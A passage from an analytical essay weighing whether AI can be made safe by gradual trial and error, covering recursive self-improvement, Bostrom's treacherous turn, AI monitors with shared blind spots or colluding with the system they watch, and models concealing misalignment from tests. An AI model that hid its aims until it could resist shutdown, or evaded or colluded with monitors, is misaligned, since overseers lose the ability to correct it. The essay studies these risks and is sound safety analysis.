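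Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that improvement will eventually level off but sees no reason why it should level off just below human ability. He also cited Pinker's 2023 remark that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and Pinker's doubt that they would improve exponentially. Alexander pointed out that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

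Alexander is more convincing than Brooks on whether AI will pass human ability. He is less convincing on experiments. The Navier–Stokes result is little evidence of how fast AI could learn things that require experiments, because a mathematician can prove a theorem without running any. His reply also describes a long series of numbered systems, each somewhat better than the last, which is what Brooks expects too. The two men disagree mainly about how much protection these intermediate systems give.

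In a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) made fun of the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, in which the superintelligence does a great deal of good before it turns on people. That ending may well be improbable, but a system that behaved this way would give people nothing to fix during the years when they were supposed to be learning from it. Ordinary engineering practice has no obvious answer to a machine whose first failure is catastrophic.

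### LeCun's jet engine

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now fear that AI could escape control, but LeCun does not. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he objected to the idea that a slight mistake in a superintelligent system would be fatal as soon as someone switched it on. He compared that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and flying a thousand people across the ocean in it untested. Nobody would do that, and airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering.

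LeCun added that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but expertise to design one that doesn't. He said that Hinton and Bengio "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe". This is close to Brooks's charge, although Brooks accuses the pessimists of failing to imagine the years before the danger.

His own remedy is to build the objectives into the machine. It would search for a way to carry out its task, but its design would prevent any output that broke a fixed set of guardrails. He admitted that someone would have to write the guardrails but thought this no harder than writing laws for people. But legislators discover loopholes when somebody uses them, and they can close them afterwards because the state is still stronger than that person, an advantage people might not have over an AI. Any fixed list will also leave something out, which is Russell's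 problem of the neglected variables.

LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He still thinks language models are a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. His aviation argument has a problem either way. If he is right, the most capable future machines will differ in kind from the chatbots people are now learning to correct, and some of that experience won't apply. If he is wrong, language models will keep getting more powerful without the built-in objectives he relies on for safety.

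### OpenAI's case for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI made the same idea company policy. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement from March 2025, says the company used to picture AGI arriving in a single moment and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the earlier view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they warranted. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, for almost nine months. The company now holds that developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what people do with it. It calls this iterative deployment and says the approach also gives society time to adapt.

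The statement is more open than most versions of the argument about basing safety policy on a forecast. Releasing each new system is sensible if progress comes in small steps. But if a large step comes, the lessons from the previous system may not apply, and OpenAI will have given up the habit of extra caution that the old view called for.

Companies also decide how much more capable each public release is than the last. The Navier–Stokes model that Alexander mentions was internal, so OpenAI's staff were working with something more capable than anything its customers had seen. A company can improve its models in many small steps but release only some of the versions, so that the public sees larger jumps than its engineers do. A company that earns its money from releases also has an interest in believing that they make everyone safer. The belief may still be true, but that interest is a reason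 to look for independent evidence.

A release can also be hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes of a failure. But if the company has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloaded them can keep using the faulty version.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed version of the optimistic case, and it holds even if laboratories progress very fast. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products, which they call innovation, and from adoption and diffusion. Narayanan gives an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product built on them, and the early adopters are individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limits,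 and Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and dangers come mainly from the later stages.

Some of their best evidence comes from hospitals. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had drawn on doctors' own diagnoses of the condition it was meant to predict. Failures like this make hospitals, courts and insurers cautious, and many still prefer simple statistical formulas that are decades old.

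Safety requirements slowed the development of driverless cars. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Developers of driverless cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took them more than twenty years because they could not put many more cars on the road until the previous round had gone well. Some developers also stayed cautious despite competition. Waymo, which had the most cautious reputation, took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its driverless division after safety failures. The essay also lists older industries, such as steamboats and meatpacking, in which companies competed by cutting corners until regulation made them pay for the harm.

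Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to the paper-clip machine. An AI system has to perform well in less important decisions before anyone gives it important ones, and a system that takes commands too literally "would fail these earlier tests". A robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the clips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason, missing from Brooks's essay, why people would act on early warnings: nobody wants to pay for a robot that steals.

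The argument works well for machines that are incompetent or naive. It is weaker for a system that understands what its testers want to see, because such a system would pass their tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" that developers can address by using other AI systems and by inspecting models' internals. Calling it an engineering problem doesn't show that engineers will solve it in time, and experiments on models are needed to find out whether those methods keep working as models improve.

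For the dangers that remain, they recommend resilience (the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it) over nonproliferation (limits on who can have powerful AI). Limits fail all at once when someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, whereas resilience spreads the defence among many people. For example, they would protect against AI-designed phishing emails with better spam filters rather than trying to build a model that can never write one.

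### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander helped write. They thought that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most careful users, whereas the most aggressive ones would set the pace. Two days before they began writing, xAI had updated its chatbot Grok, which started calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. Earlier tests had evidently not stopped the release.

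More importantly, the first users in their scenario, and the ones who matter most, are the AI laboratories themselves. A laboratory's researchers can use a new model to build the next one without waiting for a hospital committee to approve it. Long delays in schools and factories would then slow AI's benefits but not the growth of its abilities.

Both sides agree that progress will be continuous. The AI Futures Project replies that an exponential curve is continuous too, and so is the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one next to it, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, which may be true only at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies.

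Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said the main limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world trials, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, the runaway loop in which AI builds better AI. That concession has become more significant since METR estimated in November 2026 how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Faster research means their view of the outside limits will be tested much sooner, though it doesn't refute that view.

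Kapoor and Narayanan made another concession in May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson had considered whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they replied that attackers can do damage without waiting for whole organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against misuse, and their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. The same reasoning seems to apply to a misaligned system acting on its own, which would not have to wait for companies to reorganise either.

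Their historical example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. For a while worms gave attackers a huge advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and sending out repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Attackers could use the automated testing tools too, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to their own systems. Iterative correction succeeded in this case, but the damage, though expensive, left the defenders able to try again.

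Kapoor and Narayanan also call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame the weakness of ordinary policymaking in the United States. They see this as a reason to do better, but it also casts some doubt on Brooks's premise that people will adjust in time, because governments have mostly not made the adjustments his supporters recommend.

### Airliners

Aviation's safety record is the optimists' best example. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization, about 550 airline passengers died in 1950, or roughly two for every 100 million passenger-kilometres. In 2019 about 240 people died, although passengers flew some 300 times as far in total, so the death rate per passenger-kilometre had fallen by a factor of several hundred.

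Measuring deaths by distance flown slightly overstates how much safer flying has become, because most crashes happen near take-off or landing and today's flights are longer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra avoided this problem in *Airline safety* (2024) by counting passenger boardings instead. They found that the risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, an improvement of about 39 times that came long after the jet age had begun.

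The start of the jet age shows how the learning worked. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC grounded its Comet fleet. Engineers had not found the cause when they made about sixty modifications to cover every possibility they could think of, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

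This time the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a whole Comet into a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 that the aircraft had actually flown. Repeated stretching had weakened the metal, and a crack had spread from the corner of an opening in the skin.

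De Havilland had tested for this before the crashes, and its test cabin had lasted more than 16,000 cycles. But its engineers had used a section already overloaded in an earlier strength test. The overload had toughened the metal at the points where cracks begin, so the test made the aircraft look safer than it was. AI developers face a comparable problem if a model behaves better under test than in ordinary use.

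Other manufacturers learned from the inquiry, and regulators came to expect proof that an airframe could survive fatigue. In October 1958 a redesigned Comet flew the first transatlantic jet service. LeCun imagined someone attempting such a flight without tests, but De Havilland had tested the original Comet, and 56 people died before anyone found out what the tests had missed. In a note inserted into the LeCun interview, TIME's editors wrote that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety.

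Even a mature industry can see the cause of a failure and still respond too slowly. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and investigators soon suspected software that had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator calculated that, without a repair, about fifteen more might crash over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the repair worked, but they already had most of the information they needed after the first crash.

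### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than its reputation suggests. *Our World in Data* estimates that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with almost 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Even so, its record supports the optimists less clearly than aviation's does.

Reactor designers could not learn mainly by letting reactors fail, so they worked out possible accidents on paper and built in protection beforehand, including the thick containment buildings around most Western reactors. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the containment held and very little radiation escaped. Much of the industry's good record comes from anticipating disasters, and pessimists want AI developers to do the same kind of work.

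Operators who had early warnings often failed to pass them on. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the staff misread their instruments and cut off the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the staff there had made the same mistake at low power, with no serious harm. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged the company to warn its customers, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

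Chernobyl had a similar history with far worse results. Its control rods had a flaw that could briefly raise the reactor's power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Soviet engineers had seen the effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania, but they did not correct it. In April 1986 the flaw helped cause the explosion that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor. About 30 people died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. After the accident, the Soviet Union modified its other reactors of that type. At Fukushima, the operating company had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible at a plant designed for less than six. It was still studying the risk when a tsunami of about 15 metres struck in March 2011.

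Each of these disasters had a smaller or theoretical version beforehand, which fits the early-warning premise. People in the right organisations knew about the warnings, but the correction still came after the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the public also reacted so strongly that many countries held nuclear power back. That limited the danger too, though it was not much like the smooth learning LeCun describes.

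### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol did its harm slowly and in small doses, and people noticed the harm at the start. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey became delirious and died. Newspapers reported the deaths, several cities banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the manufacturers suspended sales while the US Surgeon General held a conference.

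At about that time the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that if sales went on, lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel, in cars that needed it, before the public or the government recognized the problem. A committee of experts spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended more research, most of which the lead industry paid for over the next forty years.

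Manufacturers enclosed the process at the refineries, and the sudden deaths largely stopped. Iterative correction had worked on the failure that everyone could see, which made leaded petrol look safe while cars spread lead over cities. No doctor could show that petrol had made a particular child less intelligent. Scientists needed better instruments, long studies and uncontaminated samples for comparison to demonstrate the damage.

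American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973. It helped that lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. The average amount of lead in young children's blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824 million points. The first serious rule came almost half a century after Henderson's warning, and sales for cars did not end worldwide until almost a century after it.

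Slow harms are sometimes corrected sooner. Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Only a few companies made them, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes, whereas the companies that best understood leaded petrol had the most to lose from a ban.

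### What iterative correction needs

The Comet inquiry succeeded because the crashes were impossible to miss, investigators could trace the cause from the wreckage, and the government could ground the fleet without the manufacturer's consent. For decades, almost none of this was true of leaded petrol. Chernobyl shows that knowing the cause does little good when the people who could act on it don't want to, and Boeing's second crash shows that this can happen even in the industry with the best safety record.

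AI will probably produce both kinds of case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of its uses to resemble transport, where people can easily trace an injury to a faulty product, and others to resemble social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the products do. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files is like the airliners. Millions of people slowly handing their judgement to a machine would be much closer to leaded petrol. So would a system that had learned to conceal its faults, because developers who repaired only the behaviour they could see might, like the refineries, make a dangerous product look safe.

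The size of a failure also matters because it can determine whether people are able to correct the technology afterwards. After every aviation crash, engineers, regulators and passengers could still demand something better. A strict loss of control would by definition end people's ability to correct the machine, so they couldn't apply what they learned from the accident. The AI Futures Project makes this point when it says that humanity gets "exactly one chance" at the biggest risk. Optimists can fairly answer that smaller failures should come first and teach the same lesson with less harm. But nuclear power had such failures, and its operators learned much less from them than they could have.

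The aircraft investigators also had time to work. Four and a half years passed between the crash near Naples and the redesigned Comet's first transatlantic service, and the physics of metal fatigue did not change in that time. An AI company may release several new models while it is still working out why an old one failed. Its repair then has to work on a system that did not exist when the failure occurred.

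## How control could be lost abruptly after gradual progress

Engineers can make a technology safe by trial and error only while it changes more slowly than they learn. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, the technology might begin to change faster than engineers learn, even without a sudden invention. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since worked out the conditions under which an explosion would follow, and they are less certain than Good was that it would happen.

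### Progress that outruns repair

As an invented example, suppose that AI systems double in capability in one year, and that each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before because better AI does better research. The first ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the next ten take less than six months. Suppose also that engineers always need four months to find and repair a fault. At the start, AI improves by about a quarter in that time. After ten doublings, it improves more than sixteenfold, and the faulty system is no longer in use by the time the repair is ready.

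Nothing in this example jumps, so Brooks's gradual-arrival premise holds. His correction premise fails, because the later systems leave people no time to learn.

Doublings could also take longer if the difficulty of improving AI (Bostrom's "recalcitrance") grows faster than AI's contribution to research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare these two forces in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to match the text generator GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700.

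The feedback condition depends on how much the flow of new improvements rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient and the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. If the flow rises by less than 1%, each percentage gain takes longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates without additional researchers or chips. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1%, so companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. AI could be different because AI systems can help do the research.

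With some simplifying assumptions, Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition into a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the third, they use an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep progress from slowing, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

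Nobody has properly measured the middle quantity, the productivity gain per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Its engineers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded in September that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They thought even the fourfold estimate was too high, but they also expected the gain per point to keep rising. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic fits that expectation, though it doesn't measure the threshold.

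Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a later stage, when AI can do all the work of AI research. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the paper's model, a company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at once. Whether it kept accelerating would depend on how quickly further improvements became harder to find. The paper's authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, found that AI software had probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. If that continued, better software would add more than enough research to offset the growing difficulty, and AI could become far more capable within months without new chips.

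This is consistent with the September calculation, which concerned AI that still does only part of the research. Together, the two results describe a process that could look harmless for years and then change fundamentally as AI takes over the last human tasks.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two more feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps produce more of them. Both loops depend on factories and equipment. A software explosion would give the least warning, because outsiders would see no new factories or surge in chip orders.

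### What could limit an explosion

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A million automated researchers might therefore speed up progress only a little, because they would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

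In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily these companies could replace computing power with researchers. In their model, an explosion is possible if this estimate is above 1, because extra thinking can then make up for scarce chips. Below 1, the shortage of chips holds research back however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

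Their first estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they accounted for experiments on larger models needing more computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. So two reasonable assumptions gave almost opposite answers.

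The data are too limited to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second estimate.

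Tasks that only humans can do might also slow AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let a company get more AI research from each chip from those that reduce the share of research tasks that still need a person. Its model treats research tasks as complements, so doing one faster is a poor substitute for doing another. If an AI couldn't choose promising experiments, people would still have to choose them at human speed, however many copies of the AI were running. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection about chips.

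Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research might speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Like Tadepalli, they think AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without improving as fast at messier work.

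These limits are the best defence of Brooks against the argument from acceleration, but only if they take effect early enough. Engineers may hardly notice the improvement if chips hold back progress after AI has become twice as efficient, but they may already have lost control if that happens only after a hundredfold improvement in a few months.

Engineers could also start correcting problems faster. Paul Christiano, who defined slow takeoff by economic growth, argues this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He expects AI to gradually get better at improving itself, with no crucial threshold. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up safety research. Engineers in the invented example would then no longer need four months for every repair.

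Christiano accepts that this doesn't remove the problem. A company can tell within days whether a new algorithm trains models more cheaply, but it may not know for a long time whether a new safety method works on systems that don't exist yet. Safety research would also have to get a large enough share of the AI researchers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the capability–control gap. They point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that disaster is coming, because the safeguards may have started with a large margin, and that a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. So although acceleration could leave people with too little time, the theory doesn't establish how much time they need.

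### Good behaviour from a weak system

Brooks's early-warning premise requires dangerous traits to be visible while AI is still weak. Bostrom's treacherous turn scenario explains why they might not be. In this scenario, investigators blame early accidents with vehicles and weapons on the AI's poor judgement. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer.

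Developers then test a much more capable system in isolation. It is friendly and helpful, and becomes more so as it gets smarter, so they give it more freedom. But the system is misaligned and understands that people would switch it off if they found out, so it behaves well until it is strong enough not to need their approval. The developers had taken good behaviour that resulted from the system's weakness as evidence of what it would do when it was strong.

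Bostrom also describes a version without deceit, in which a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is powerful enough, it discovers that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. Developers who examined the earlier system would have found no secret plan, because it had not yet formed one.

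A simple calculation shows why a good record gives so little protection against a turn of this kind. Suppose that before testing a system, engineers think there is an 80% chance that it is sound, a 10% chance that it has a clumsy fault that shows up in one trial out of every hundred, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned but always behaves well while it is weak. It then passes 1,000 trials. A system with the clumsy fault would do that only about four times in 100,000, so the engineers can practically rule that fault out. The chance of hidden misalignment, however, has risen slightly, from 10% to 11%. The trials were useful, but they could not distinguish a sound system from one with hidden misalignment, the fault that matters most.

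AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that trying to correct problems can hide them. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some of the errors but stop the program from reporting others, so customers still suffer from faults that the executive can no longer see.

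Wentworth thinks developers do something similar when they train AI on human ratings of its answers, a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters consistently miss a certain kind of mistake, training doesn't discourage it, and may encourage it if the mistaken answers look better than honest ones. The system doesn't have to be trying to deceive anyone, so this can happen in weak systems too. His argument therefore affects two of Brooks's premises, because in it people do respond to the early warnings, but their response removes the warnings while leaving some of the danger.

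Wentworth goes too far when he calls this method uniquely terrible because it makes problems less visible. Developers can train a model on one set of tests and check it on another. But if they keep repairing the model until it passes the second set too, they will have no tests left to check it with.

Christiano argues that we should expect more warning than Bostrom does. Developers keep training AI to do impressive work, so a system that hid its abilities would lose out to one that used them. Before any system could design dangerous nanotechnology, people should have seen other systems do things only slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect warning of what AI can do, but a weaker reason to expect warning of its aims, since a misaligned system could do impressive work for years while waiting for a chance to stop cooperating.

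Waiting is also risky for a misaligned system. If it expects its developers to replace it within a few months, it may do better to act early, even with poor odds, and some systems would overestimate their chances. Their failed attempts would be the milder, visible failures that Brooks predicts. A treacherous turn could come without warning only if every earlier misaligned system had been patient, too weak to plan, or lucky enough not to get caught. That seems unlikely across a long series of systems from several companies, though less so if each company makes only a few large steps.

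### Using AI systems to check one another

Developers can also use some AI systems to watch others. This is one of the main advantages of gradual progress, because when a very capable system arrives, people already have slightly weaker ones that they know well. Suppose ten monitors each miss a fifth of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only about one dangerous action in ten million.

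If the monitors share a blind spot, the protection is far worse. If none of them can recognise 1% of dangerous actions, at least that 1% will get past all ten, and adding another ten with the same blind spot won't help. Shared blind spots are plausible because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods. The monitors might also be misaligned and cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch.

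Even honest monitors may disagree, and then a person has to decide which one is right. Wentworth compares that person to a medieval lord watching a stranger mix gunpowder. One AI adviser says the powder will explode, and the other says it is part of a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and testing the powder could kill him.

Christiano is more hopeful because he thinks that, in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could never have found. His point is strongest where people can check the work with a computer or a cheap experiment. The lord's problem is more likely when an AI proposes a plan whose effects will take years to appear, or one that can be properly tested only by carrying it out.

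### What 1,000 safe trials can prove

Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 trials without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. They call this the rule of three, because the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of failure-free trials.

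Even if the system never changes, this may not be safe enough. A failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the next use of the system resembles the trials. Developers break this assumption whenever they release a more capable model, and they can break it by giving the same model new powers. A model that drafts payments for an accountant to approve has never had the chance to steal, so 1,000 honest drafts are weak evidence of what it would do with direct access to the bank account.

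The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. The second row assumes the system might fail every time in situations the trials didn't cover. The third and fourth rows assume each new version fails at most twice as often as the one before.

| What changes after the 1,000 clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| 1% of uses are of a kind never tested | 1.3% |
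| One upgrade, with no new trials | 0.6% |
| Five upgrades, with no new trials | about 10% |
| Every use involves powers never tested | 100% |

A bound of 100% means that the trials alone can't rule out any failure rate, not that the system will fail. Anyone who still expects the system to be safe needs another reason, such as knowledge of how it works or evidence that similar changes did no harm before.

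Gradual development can provide such reasons. If each version is much like the last, developers can run another 1,000 trials after every upgrade and bring the bound back down to 0.3%. They can also measure how much behaviour usually changes between versions, instead of guessing that failures at most double. This is the best statistical argument for Brooks, and it works for any failure that developers can safely allow in a trial. But they can't give a system 1,000 real opportunities to take irreversible control and count how often it does so. They have to use simulated opportunities, which a capable system may be able to distinguish from real ones.

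### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this limit on testing central to his case in 2022. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system operates at a level where misalignment would kill everyone. He believed researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and, as in ordinary science, could start again after every failure. He thought most of the danger came from having to succeed without that chance.

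Yudkowsky argued that what people learn from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Greater intelligence gives a system new options, so some problems may first appear when the system is already dangerous, and others may return after they seemed fixed. Developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour extends to dangerous ones.

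This argument is compatible with AI arriving gradually, as Brooks expects, and even with a good deal of early warning. It challenges the stronger reading of the correction premise, and with it Brooks's unstated step, because everyone might know for years that a critical try was approaching and still get it wrong.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim applies to superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe extensively on Earth, but conditions in space are different and nobody can go up to repair it. The book includes a story of how humanity dies out, but on its website, in *Resources for Part II*, they say it is not a prediction. Their argument requires some moment after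 which repair is impossible, but not that particular story.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's main claim unproven and says the outcome depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last is essentially Brooks's question. A space probe goes from a workshop to another planet in one launch, but AI companies deploy a long series of systems in the same world, each with somewhat more freedom than the last.

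*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post by LessWrong user lc, makes a similar objection using real models. It argues that the safety methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need methods that carry over from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on. The post adds that the sharp gain in capability Yudkowsky expected had not happened, although companies were already using AI heavily in AI research.

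One commenter on the post replied that the absence of a sharp gain proved little, because people still had to supervise the work closely and so AI had not yet automated research in the sense that matters. Another replied that confidence in each new model was falling, because Anthropic's checks for hidden misalignment relied partly on its models being unable to conceal it, which was becoming less certain as the models improved. If so, developers can know less about each model than they knew about the last even while the steps between models stay small, and the small steps would help much less than lc suggests.

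Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn useful things beforehand. Researchers can build small models with deliberate faults, set standards for understanding what happens inside a network, and train systems continuously as their intelligence rises. He also doubts that one system will suddenly acquire the power to defeat everyone. Before then, he argues, other AI systems would have transformed human research or caused a disaster by less exotic means.

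Christiano is nevertheless much less reassuring than Brooks. He thinks humanity could fail even though the science is manageable, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment. Customers will demand fixes for faults that spoil the product, but they have no reason to complain about a system that works perfectly and would betray them only in circumstances that haven't arisen. He also sees a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems take power with little opportunity for resistance. He estimates that less than a year could pass between AI that only does research and AI that controls nearly everything.

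The critics are probably right that no single moment will divide safe AI from deadly AI. Having many critical tries instead of one helps only if people can survive some of the failures and learn from them. If twenty systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether would be about 82%.

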